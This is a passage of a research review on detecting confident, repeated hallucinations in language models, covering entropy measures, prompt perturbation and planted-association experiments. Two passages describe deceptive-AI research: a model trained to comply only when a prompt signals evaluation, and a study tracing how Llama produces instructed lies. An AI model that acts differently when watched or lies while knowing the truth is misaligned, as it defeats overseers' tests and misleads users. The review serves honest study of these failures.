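Disagreement among answers has its own problem of identification, since it can reflect ignorance or, as with the composite numbers, several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, analyse this mathematically. They compare the model's answer distribution, p, with a true distribution, p*. If a question has one right answer, p* gives it a probability of 1. If it has several, p* is spread over them. They measure the model's ignorance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

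KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p)

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as the model gives less probability to answers that should have more.

For a question with one right answer, the formula for ignorance reduces to −ln p(right answer), and high entropy is a reliable sign of ignorance. If a model gives Turin a probability of 0.5, Milan 0.3 and Genoa 0.2, its ignorance is at least ln 2, or 0.69, whichever city is right. Since Sarteno was born in Genoa, it is ln 5, or 1.61. Low entropy is not a reliable sign of knowledge, because a model that gives Turin a probability of 98.2% and Genoa 1.8% has an entropy of only 0.09 but an ignorance of about 4.0. Tomov and colleagues prove that such cases must be uncommon if the model is often confident and does well on average. This explains why semantic entropy works on ordinary trivia, but a result about averages is little help to someone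 who meets one of the exceptions.

When questions may have several right answers, high entropy stops being reliable too. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution p over K answers, one possible true distribution makes the model's ignorance 0 and another makes it at least ln K. Ignorance is 0 if the true distribution equals p. It is at least ln K if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, because that answer's probability can't exceed 1/K. For instance, a model asked to name one essential component of the fire triangle might answer "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" a third of the time each. Its entropy would be 1.10, and every answer would be right. A model that divides its answers equally among three birthplaces for Sarteno also has an entropy of 1.10, but at least two thirds of its answers are wrong.

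This result differs from the argument about internal causes because the missing information is about the world, not the model. It also covers only detectors that use the probabilities alone. A detector that also used the question might recognise that the fire triangle has three components.

To test existing methods, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers and estimated p* from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For pairs of questions, they measured how often each method gave the higher score to the one the model knew less about. On trivia questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 across six open models, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.52–0.59 on one of the new sets and 0.57–0.67 on the other. Probes on the models' internal activations did little better on these sets.

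These scores are low partly because the definition of ignorance is strict. A model that always answered "heat" would count as very ignorant because it gives almost no probability to "fuel" or "oxygen", even though "heat" would satisfy a user who wanted one component.

One of the tested methods, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), was designed for questions with several answers. It adds misleading text to the prompt, such as a candidate answer repeated several times, and measures how far the model's answers shift. They should shift little if the model has the relevant knowledge. On the harder of the two new sets, however, the method scored only 0.53–0.60. Tomov and colleagues argue that it depends on unrealistic assumptions, since models often follow a misleading prompt even when they have that knowledge.

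An ambiguous question can also make a model look too confident. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models tend to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question, so uncertainty scores are lower for these questions than for ones the models simply get wrong. A repeated answer that a benchmark marks as false may therefore be correct under another reading of the question. This possibility is worth ruling out before looking for a fault in the model.

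The content of disagreeing answers can help to separate ambiguity from ignorance. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples named Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. The model evidently had the facts, and the question was unclear. Nan and colleagues had a second model read ten answers to each question and attribute the disagreement to ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. They then clarified the questions and sampled again. If the labels were right, clarification should have reduced entropy most for questions labelled ambiguous. On a set of ambiguous questions, it reduced Llama 3 8B's entropy by 37% where the label was ambiguity and by 24% where it was a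 knowledge gap. For GPT-3.5, the reductions were 42% and 30%.

So the labels carry some information, but the gaps are small. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these indirect signs to check against, not true labels. *Do not Abstain!* (2025) also gives a reason to be cautious about letting a model diagnose itself, since models tended to call a question ambiguous and seldom admitted that they lacked the ability to answer it. More importantly for confident falsehoods, Nan and colleagues diagnose only questions whose entropy exceeds a threshold, so their method would never examine a question that the model answered with "Turin" all ten times.

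### Varying the prompt

Clarifying a question changes the prompt, and therefore the distribution of answers. Nan and colleagues describe an earlier method based on this idea, by Hou and colleagues, which generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the model's answers across them. If the model always names Borden for January 1920 and Meighen for December 1920, the ambiguity explains why its answers to the original question varied. If its answers still vary within each version, it probably lacks the knowledge. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) also alters the input to detect whether a question is ambiguous, before any attempt to resolve the ambiguity.

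If the questioner can change the prompt, they can compare the distributions of answers to different prompts, and the argument against sampling no longer applies in its original form. To investigate the answer "Turin", an engineer could ask where several invented composers with Italian names were born. If the model answers "Turin" for most of them, it may be guessing a likely city for Sarteno as well. If it gives other cities, Sarteno's name seems to matter, which points to an association or a memorised falsehood. The engineer could then ask where she was born before she moved to Turin to conduct. A switch to "Genoa" would suggest that the model had the right fact and that the association had been overriding it, though a lucky guess would look the same.

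The variety of prompts matters, not just their number. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple case in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*. A model watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and estimates its speed. The right answer depends on how many pixels the droplet moves, how many millimetres each pixel represents according to the ruler, and the frame rate. Suppose the researchers relabel the ruler so that each pixel represents twice the distance, and the model's answer stays the same. The model may be tracking the droplet but ignoring the ruler, or ignoring the whole video and repeating a stock number. A more extreme relabelling would not distinguish these explanations, because the answer would stay the same in both cases. Enlarging the picture, including the ruler, would distinguish them, because a model that tracks pixels without reading the ruler would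 report a higher speed, while a model repeating a stock number would not.

The theorem assumes that the model's answer is a constant times its n inputs, each raised to some power θ, where θ is 0 for an input that the model ignores. If the researchers multiply the inputs by a₁, …, aₙ and the answer changes by a ratio r, then

ln r = θ₁ ln a₁ + … + θₙ ln aₙ

Each change gives one linear equation for n unknowns, so it takes at least n independent changes to determine which inputs the model uses. The formula is restrictive, and the only model that Khanbayov and colleagues tested with all three kinds of change did not fit it. The formula does not apply to questions about birthplaces, where the answer isn't a number. It also covers only which inputs affect an answer, and the same inputs could affect it through different internal steps. Still, the reasoning carries over in a general way, in that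 asking the same kind of question more forcefully can't replace asking a different kind.

Researchers have applied a similar idea to false associations. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The right answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, which may be because the record label has a much stronger link with him in the training data. If so, removing the label's name should move the model towards Stewart. If the model had answered correctly because of the clue about the All-Stars, removing that clue should merely make it unsure.

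Tong and colleagues' detector tests for this difference. It finds the keyword that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, removes it, and measures how the other keywords then affect the preference. With Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about scientists where the model had the relevant knowledge, a classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. On school mathematics, where an error may build up over many steps, the detector reached only 0.747.

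The comparison shows how much changes to the prompt can add, but it does not test outputs alone, because the detector uses the likelihoods of candidate answers and part of the procedure replaces a keyword's vectors inside the model with an average vector. Tong and colleagues also use repeated answers and separate tests of the model's knowledge to sort errors into missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the context and unstable inference. They warn that these labels describe the dominant observable pattern and do not uniquely identify the underlying mechanism.

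An engineer can also put the same question to other models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model answered consistently, its wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than its right answers did. If one model keeps answering "Turin" and several others answer "Genoa", "Turin" is probably an error, and the fact was evidently available to learn. But the disagreement doesn't show whether the first model failed to learn the fact or failed to retrieve it.

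### If no prompt could reveal the difference

Suppose two models give the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt, although one stores a false birthplace for Sarteno and the other stores the right one but always suppresses it. A reader could reasonably ask why the difference matters, since users would receive the same answers from both models, including the same false ones. On this view, an internal cause is of practical interest only if it affects behaviour, in which case it will show up in the answers to some prompt.

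The objection is right about anyone who can only write prompts. Adding a reference text or an instruction to be careful changes the input, and two models that match on every input would respond to that change in the same way. Someone limited to such repairs would therefore gain nothing from telling the two models apart.

But nobody can establish that two language models match on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Any real test covers a tiny fraction of them, and models that agree on that fraction may differ elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by training Llama 3.2 3B to follow a rule whenever the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly in those tests but behaved differently when the signal was implicit. Similarly, a hidden instruction about Sarteno might take effect only when a question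 includes a certain phrase, and testers who never used that phrase would miss it. Behavioural tests are still useful, as Santos-Grueiro stresses, but their conclusions apply only to the kinds of prompt they cover.

The other reply is that some repairs change the model itself. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input, and the match can be checked completely. One network came from an evolutionary process in which people were not aiming for a fixed target, the other came from standard training on the finished picture, and their internal organisation is very different. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network's picture tended to change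 in coherent ways, while the trained network's did so much less. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match on everything observed and still respond differently when someone changes them.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models. But the example shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ after the same repair. If an engineer removed whatever was suppressing Sarteno's birthplace, the model that had stored the right one could answer "Genoa", while the model that had stored a false one would still answer "Turin".

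## Detector tests on wrong answers that repeat

Semantic entropy cannot flag "Turin" when all ten samples agree on it, and this weakness is well known. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that uncertainty-based detectors often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. How much this matters depends on how many real errors are of this kind and whether any output-based score can still detect them.

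### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confident in a false answer because it never learned the right one. To exclude that case, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used only questions that the model answered correctly in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled, as in *HACK*. They then asked the same questions in a slightly different setting and collected the ones the model got wrong.

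The researchers used two prompt settings. In the "child" setting, the user asks for help with a big school project and says some of the material is hard to understand. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, the model answers as Bob, the weaker of two students taking a general knowledge test that he only needs to pass, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither prompt includes false information about the subject of the question. The models were base and chat versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Errors of this type were uncommon. In the child setting, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 17,180 questions from the TriviaQA dataset correctly and got 643 wrong, after the researchers discarded doubtful cases such as synonyms.

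Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Even at that threshold, between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were classified as certain. That share would have been higher with the natural proportions, because wrong answers were so rare that a lower threshold would have misclassified fewer answers overall.

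Chat training seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's had at least 0.9. In one example, the chat version of Llama had passed the check by answering that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off "hydrogen chloride", but then gave "hydrogen gas" a probability of 0.98.

However, answers this study counts as "certain" can have fairly low probabilities. For base Mistral, the best threshold on token probability was 0.5, and one published example, from Gemma, has a probability of 0.31. If the models were sampled ten times, many of these errors would not appear every time, so the 10–40% figure does not estimate how many errors repeat.

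### Whether the certain errors are noise

Some wrong answers will exceed any certainty threshold by chance, so finding high-certainty errors is weak evidence by itself. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced such errors in the child and Alice-Bob settings. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they drew 10,000 random sets of the same size from each setting's hallucinations.

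For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27.4%, against 3.6% expected by chance. If each list had 100 questions, the two would share about 43, instead of the seven expected by chance. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 16.7% against 2.7%, or about 29 shared questions instead of five. Overlap exceeded chance for all six models, on both question sets and with all three measures.

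If high certainty were an accident of one prompt, the certain errors in each setting would be like a random sample of that setting's errors, and their overlap would be close to chance. They overlapped far more than that, which is evidence against noise. The result is weaker evidence that certain errors are a special kind of error, because the *least* certain errors also overlapped far more than chance (17.9% for Llama on TriviaQA). A model's certainty about a question, high or low, apparently carries over from one prompt to another, somewhat more strongly at the high end.

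A faulty reference answer would also make a correct, confident answer count as an error in both settings. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma gave the standard term, "species richness", but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Gemma's chat version named Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, who had the role in the 1960s series. Simhi and colleagues' filters removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent hallucinations, but cases like these remained, and the overlap test can't measure how many.

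### Errors sorted by repetition

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) sorted errors by how often the same wrong answer came back. The study tested four models on three collections of factual questions and drew three samples per question, changing only the random seed. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, write from left to right, as most language models do. The other two, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, are diffusion language models, which start with an answer that is all blanks and fill it in over many steps.

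A question counted as a hallucination if none of the three samples contained the right answer. The researchers called the error a Ghost if at least two samples agreed and Flickering if all three differed. LLaDA produced a Ghost when it answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Asked who composed *The Mission*, it produced a Flickering error, answering "various", James Horner and The Doors instead of Ennio Morricone.

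The researchers then scored each question by how much its three answers disagreed. Across the twelve combinations of model and collection, this score had an AUROC of 0.80–0.96 on varying errors but only 0.34–0.55 on repeated ones. A value below 0.5 means the three answers tended to disagree less when they repeated an error than when they were correct.

An overall AUROC hides this difference because it averages the two figures, weighted by how common each type of error is. On TriviaQA, 77% of LLaDA's errors were repeated, so its overall figure is 0.77 × 0.51 + 0.23 × 0.96, or about 0.61. Only 30% of Dream's errors were repeated, and the same calculation gives about 0.77. A detector could look much better on one model than on another mainly because the second model repeats more of its errors.

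### The circularity in the gap

Much of the gap between repeated and varying errors follows from how the study defines them. The disagreement score is the share of the three answer pairs that differ: 0 if all three answers agree, 0.67 if only two agree, and 1 if none do. An error counts as varying only if no two answers agree, so nearly every varying error gets the highest possible score. The AUROC for varying errors then depends only on how often correct questions also score 1. If 10% of them did, the AUROC would be 0.95, because the other 90% would score lower and ties count as half.

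Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic defining the two groups is almost perfectly correlated with the score they test (−0.94 to −1.00), so they treat the raw gap as a description of agreement-based detection, not as independent evidence. They then kept the groups fixed and tried other scores. One compares the words of the complete responses, and another compares their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The gap shrank to 0.13–0.29 with the word-based score and 0.08–0.26 with the embedding-based score, but remained positive in all twelve combinations.

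These scores still measure how much the same three responses differ, so they are only partly independent. For a stricter test, the researchers drew 18 samples from LLaDA for each of 150 questions, used nine to sort the errors and scored the other nine. On TriviaQA the gap was about 0.3 with either score. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, it was only 0.07 with the word score and 0.02 with the embedding score.

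Another test used the steps by which a diffusion model fills in a single answer, rather than comparing several samples. These steps show when each word became fixed and how confident the model was just before, for example. The AUROC on repeated errors rose to 0.60–0.79, so these errors are at least partly detectable. They were still harder to detect than errors that varied, clearly so for LLaDA but on only one of three collections for Dream. An output-based detector cannot use this method because it has no access to the model's intermediate steps.

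*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter definition of repetition. An error counted as repeated only if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy performed at about chance level or below on these errors, as the definition almost guarantees. But P(True), in which the model judges a single answer, also did worse on them, with an AUROC 0.09–0.15 lower. Anyone with access to token probabilities can compute this score. The table shows the range of AUROC in both studies.

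| Score | What counts as a repeated error | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among answers | At least 2 of 3 samples agree | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Difference in wording | At least 2 of 3 samples agree | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 |
| Difference between embeddings | At least 2 of 3 samples agree | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | All 16 answers agree | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
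| Token probability | All 16 answers agree | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | All 16 answers agree | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

Repeated errors do seem harder to detect, even for methods that don't count agreement. The disadvantage is probably closer to 0.1 or 0.2 than to the 0.4 in the raw comparison. P(True) can still recognise repeated errors to some extent, so the failure of semantic entropy doesn't mean that every output-based method fails.

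### How common repeated errors are

The share of errors that repeat varies widely between studies, and within Darshan and colleagues' data it ranges from 16% for Dream on PopQA to 77% for LLaDA on TriviaQA. These figures depend on a rule that treats answers as equal if they share enough words. When the researchers instead required each answer to entail the other, as semantic entropy does, the range fell to 7–56%, and LLaDA's share on PopQA dropped from 65% to 20%. Some of the "repeated errors" were not false answers. In one published example, Llama replied three times that it could not determine which St George's Cathedral the question meant.

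Under a stricter definition, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading comprehension test. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into a single group for 39–99% of hallucinated questions, and semantic entropy for GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of only 0.48–0.62. The 99% comes from financial summaries with similar names and nearby figures. Pawar and colleagues group answers by embedding similarity, and two sentences that differ in a single digit can have very similar embeddings, so some of these answers may have differed on the key figure.

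Whether a wrong answer repeats also depends on the sampling temperature. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, resampled wrong answers to which two chat models had given an average token probability of at least 0.95. About 70% persisted at temperature 0.7, but fewer than half did at temperature 1. These percentages are rough at best, because the paper gives two different counts of such errors for the same model and questions.

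Repeated errors do not seem to become less common as models get larger. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The number of varying errors fell sharply as model size increased, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of all errors, and checking whether answers agree will become a less useful way to detect them.

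Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Darshan and colleagues had LLaDA and Dream answer the same 600 questions, and both models were wrong on 347 of them. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave *Bleak House* once and two other wrong titles. Labels based on three samples are noisy, since about a fifth of LLaDA's changed when the researchers used 18 samples, but noise alone is unlikely to produce such a one-sided result.

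### Attempts to repair the blind spot

When all the sampled answers agree, a detector needs some other information to tell a repeated error from a repeated truth. Semantic Energy, the method of Ma and colleagues, takes it from the model's raw scores. For n sampled answers that all have the same meaning, the score is

E = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ

where zᵢₜ is the raw score of the t-th token in answer i, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens in that answer. The name comes from physics, where a state with lower energy is more stable. Suppose "Turin" has a raw score of 12 and "Genoa" has 8, while for a much more famous composer the model gives "Vienna" a score of 22 and the runner-up 18. Both leads are 4 points, so the first choice has a probability of about 98% in both cases and semantic entropy is likely to be 0. The energies are −12 and −22, which makes "Turin" the more suspect answer.

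Ma and colleagues tested the method on two models, using one Chinese and one English set of questions. When all the answers to a question agreed, they were wrong 14% to 44% of the time. Across all questions, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC by 0.03–0.06 compared with semantic entropy, but on the questions with full agreement it still misranked at least one in three pairs of right and wrong answers. The researchers concede that raw scores are not strictly energies. Standard training does not reward any particular overall level of the scores, so any meaning in that level is a side effect of how training starts and of limits on the weights.

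If low raw scores indicated that a model had seen little about a subject, they might help distinguish a guess about Sarteno from a memorised false birthplace, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

Pawar and colleagues also use token probabilities. Their score combines the model's uncertainty among the most likely tokens at each position with the variation in confidence across samples. When all the answers fell into one group, the typical hallucination scored higher than the typical correct answer on six of seven collections. But 21–56% of hallucinations, depending on the collection, scored below the median correct answer. An uninformative score would place about half of hallucinations below that median, so on some collections the combined score added little or nothing.

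*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training the model to give more varied answers when it is unsure, rather than changing the detector. This can expose errors that ordinary chat training has made artificially consistent. It is less likely to help when the model has learned a false birthplace as firmly as a true one.

### Repetition as evidence about the cause

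None of these studies establishes why a particular error arose. Darshan and colleagues warn that their two classes describe behaviour and do not imply different mechanisms. They tested one possible explanation, that models repeat errors on popular subjects because they fall back on whatever is most familiar. On PopQA, a subject's popularity predicted repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.41, where chance is 0.5, so errors on obscure subjects were, if anything, more likely to repeat.

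Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, or from biases that later training introduces. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. This is some evidence that the errors don't come from misconceptions so widespread that every model learns them. It doesn't rule that out, because the larger model may have seen enough correct text to overcome a misconception that misled the smaller one.

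Simhi and colleagues' design gives more evidence about the cause than the other designs do, because the initial check makes it unlikely that the model lacked the right answer. The study shows that a model can be highly certain of a wrong answer while knowing the right one. But the evidence that the model knew the right answer comes from the check, which used a different prompt, and not from the certainty of the wrong answer. The study also doesn't establish how a few sentences about a school project could turn a right answer into a wrong one. They might weaken retrieval of the fact, strengthen a competing association or make the model imitate a less reliable speaker.

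Rewording a question provides information that repeating it does not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the original error as recoverable. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they classed it as persistent. With ten paraphrases, 62% of errors were recoverable and 36% persistent. They call persistent errors "confabulations", which is almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the term.

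Seven detection methods based on uncertainty, some of which also read the model's internal states, missed 36% of recoverable errors and 34% of persistent ones. But when the methods flagged an error and attempted a correction, they succeeded for about 30% of recoverable errors and 4% of persistent ones. The rewordings therefore gave practical information about which repair might work that the detectors' miss rates did not.

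When the instructions allowed the model to answer "I don't know", the persistent share fell from 36% to 4%, as most of those errors became admissions of uncertainty. Many errors that no paraphrase had corrected were therefore guesses, made because the prompt asked for an answer, rather than firm convictions. The seven methods missed half of the persistent errors that remained, although their individual results varied widely.

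Kim and colleagues describe their labels as diagnostics, not intrinsic properties of the model, because one more paraphrase can always turn a persistent error into a recoverable one. A persistent answer of "Turin" might reflect a missing fact, a memorised falsehood or a fact that the model failed to retrieve with any of the 30 wordings. Researchers need errors with known causes to test how well any behavioural sign identifies the cause, and Tan and colleagues recommend controlled experiments for that purpose.

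## Experiments in which the cause was planted

Researchers can produce errors with a known cause by planting the cause themselves. For example, they can train two models on the same text, except that one version links certain surnames with certain cities. If the models' wrong answers differ, the researchers know that the link is the cause and can check whether a detector's score reflects it. They can also strengthen the cause gradually, which isn't possible with errors found in a finished chatbot. The main risks are that a planted cause may work differently from one that arises in ordinary training, or that the model may not learn it as intended.

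### Surnames that predict birthplaces

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted an association. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They included half of these people in the training text, each in 50 differently worded profiles, and then trained the models to answer questions about 5,000 of them.

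A probability ρ set how strongly surnames predicted attributes. Each person received the value assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. At ρ = 0.9, about 90% of people named Howell shared a birth city, and at ρ = 0 the surname carried no information.

To test detectors, the researchers invented 2,000 people the model had never read about by changing the middle names of 2,000 people in the training text. They asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups and counted every answer about the invented people as a hallucination. "Hallucination" here therefore means any answer without a basis in the training text, whether or not a reference work contradicts it.

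Three of the five detectors use the output probabilities. One is perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability of the tokens, so it is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens in its answer. The other two measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities, one of them within a sliding window. The remaining two detectors use the model's internals. One computes a score from the attention blocks, and the other is a linear probe on the activations.

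Some of the detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but AUROC fell as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most of them were of little use. The probe got worse along with the confidence scores. The same happened with SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, after further training on a mixture of web text and the invented profiles. Another version of the experiment tied the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 without this link and collapsed as the link grew stronger.

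Rough arithmetic shows why confidence scores fail here. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. A model that has learned the statistics perfectly, but whose training data never mentioned a particular Howell, should give the surname's city a probability of about 1% at ρ = 0 and about 90% at ρ = 0.9. Its output looks much more like recall at ρ = 0.9, even though it has no information about this Howell in either case. At 90%, ten samples would all name that city about 35% of the time, so sampling would often fail as well. The models in the experiments behaved roughly this way, increasingly giving unseen people the value assigned to their surname as ρ rose.

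These guesses are not unreasonable, because a guess based on the surname would be right about nine times in ten at ρ = 0.9 if the unseen Howells came from the same population as the others. The altered people have no birthplace, so the experiment tests whether a detector can tell a remembered answer from an inferred one, which is not quite the same as telling true from false. Diagnosing the cause depends on the difference between memory and inference, and none of the five scores captured it reliably. The activations may still contain this information even though the probe failed, because a linear classifier is only one way to look for it.

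### Training the models to refuse

Wang and colleagues also tried to train models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" to questions about unseen people, by adding such questions with that answer to the training data. They then tested each model on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. Both groups' names followed the same distribution, so the model couldn't refuse merely because a name looked unusual.

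As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Larger models did no better. In one mid-sized model that was analyzed more closely, nearly all of the lost accuracy came from refusals. The model answered "I don't know" about people it had been trained on but rarely gave a wrong answer about them.

The planted association mostly filled gaps where the model had no fact to retrieve. If it had been overriding stored facts, the model should have given known people the wrong city, and it seldom did. The planted cause resembles Brenda Johnston's "Portland" more than Barack Obama's "Chicago", so the experiment provides little evidence about cases in which a model has the right answer but a stronger association overrides it.

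### A proof for a simpler learner

The paper also gives a mathematical explanation based on kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of the training points, with more weight on similar ones. The points lie on a sphere, and each has a label of +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, and in another 99% are −1. These two regions represent surnames that predict a city, and together they cover roughly a fraction ρ of the sphere. Everywhere else +1 and −1 are equally likely and assigned at random, so a learner can only memorise the labels.

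The best prediction for a new point, f(x), is the average label at that location. In the first region it is

0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

In the second it is −0.98, and in the coin-flip region it is 0. The size of the prediction, |f(x)|, serves as the learner's confidence, and the detector flags any point where it falls below a threshold τ. Ideally the detector would pass the points in the training data and flag new ones. What happens depends on the learner:

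- A learner with a penalty on complexity ignores the coin flips. Its confidence is close to 0 throughout that region, even at points it trained on, so the detector flags facts the learner has seen.
- A learner that treats only nearly identical points as similar memorises every label and predicts about 0 everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the learner has picked up no patterns.
- A learner that memorises every label and still predicts well elsewhere, which statisticians call benign overfitting, is the closest of these to a language model. Its confidence at new points in the two patterned regions approaches 0.98 as the data grow, so any threshold below 0.98 lets them through.

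The proof requires a smooth measure of similarity (the kernel), a target that the kernel can represent, and training points that don't coincide. It also requires benign overfitting, which Wang and colleagues obtain either by letting the number of dimensions grow with the data or by adding a narrow spike to the kernel. The result extends to neural networks with extremely wide layers, because their training can behave like kernel regression. It is uncertain how closely the result describes a real language model.

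The theorem shows that a confidence threshold cannot separate memorised labels from inferred ones if the learner generalises well. It doesn't show that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Within the theory, the confident predictions at new points are right 99% of the time.

### The same pattern in GPT-5 and other models

To test whether something similar happens outside controlled experiments, Wang and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. Nobody knows ρ for real training data, so they used a ratio from Wikipedia as a proxy. They divided the number of articles mentioning both the entity in the question and the entity in the model's answer by the number mentioning at least one of them.

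The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by co-occurrence. As co-occurrence rose, so did the models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one. On the two open models, where the researchers could run all five detectors, every detector did worse as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance in the top group.

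One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. "Computer scientist" has a co-occurrence of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve has a Wikipedia page, so the model had probably read the correct fact, and the researchers suggest that the association between her profession and the wrong answer overrode it.

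That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the surname experiment, where the researchers changed ρ and the answers changed with it. Here they measured co-occurrence without changing it, and it may correlate with other causes of confidence. Entities often appear together because they are related, so answers may be correct more often when co-occurrence is high, which would raise average confidence for a good reason. The training data may also contain more about well-known subjects than obscure ones, and Wikipedia is only part of that data. The results fit the claim that associations cause confident errors in large models, but they can't establish that an association caused any particular error.

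Output probabilities can be informative even when a model is confident. Huang and colleagues also tested detectors on high-probability answers from their two chat models without planting any cause. Sampling consistency had an AUROC of only 0.54 and 0.52, while the entropy of the output probabilities reached 0.69 and 0.73.

### An instruction to lie

An instruction can make a model give a false answer even though the model has the right one. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, compared ordinary runs of Llama 3.1 8B with runs in which the prompt told it to lie. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and translated the model's intermediate vectors into words to follow the answer as it formed.

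In the lying run, the late layers favoured "Canberra" at the question mark. At one of the formatting tokens that chat models process between the question and the reply, the leading candidates were "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model finally answered "Melbourne". The correct answer had therefore appeared inside the model before the false one replaced it.

To test this account, the researchers disabled the MLP blocks at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers. The model then lied much less and often told the truth instead, while its ordinary answers changed little. Blocking attention suggested that information about the subject ("Australia") reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result then moves to the last position around layer 13. They found a similar structure in Qwen2.5 7B, though in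 later layers.

Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen by a search that added the most important heads one at a time, reduced lying to about the model's ordinary error rate on questions it normally answered well. In the two layers where heads were tested individually, most made hardly any difference. The effect therefore does not seem to come from damaging the model just anywhere, which makes this better evidence about a cause than a successful intervention alone.

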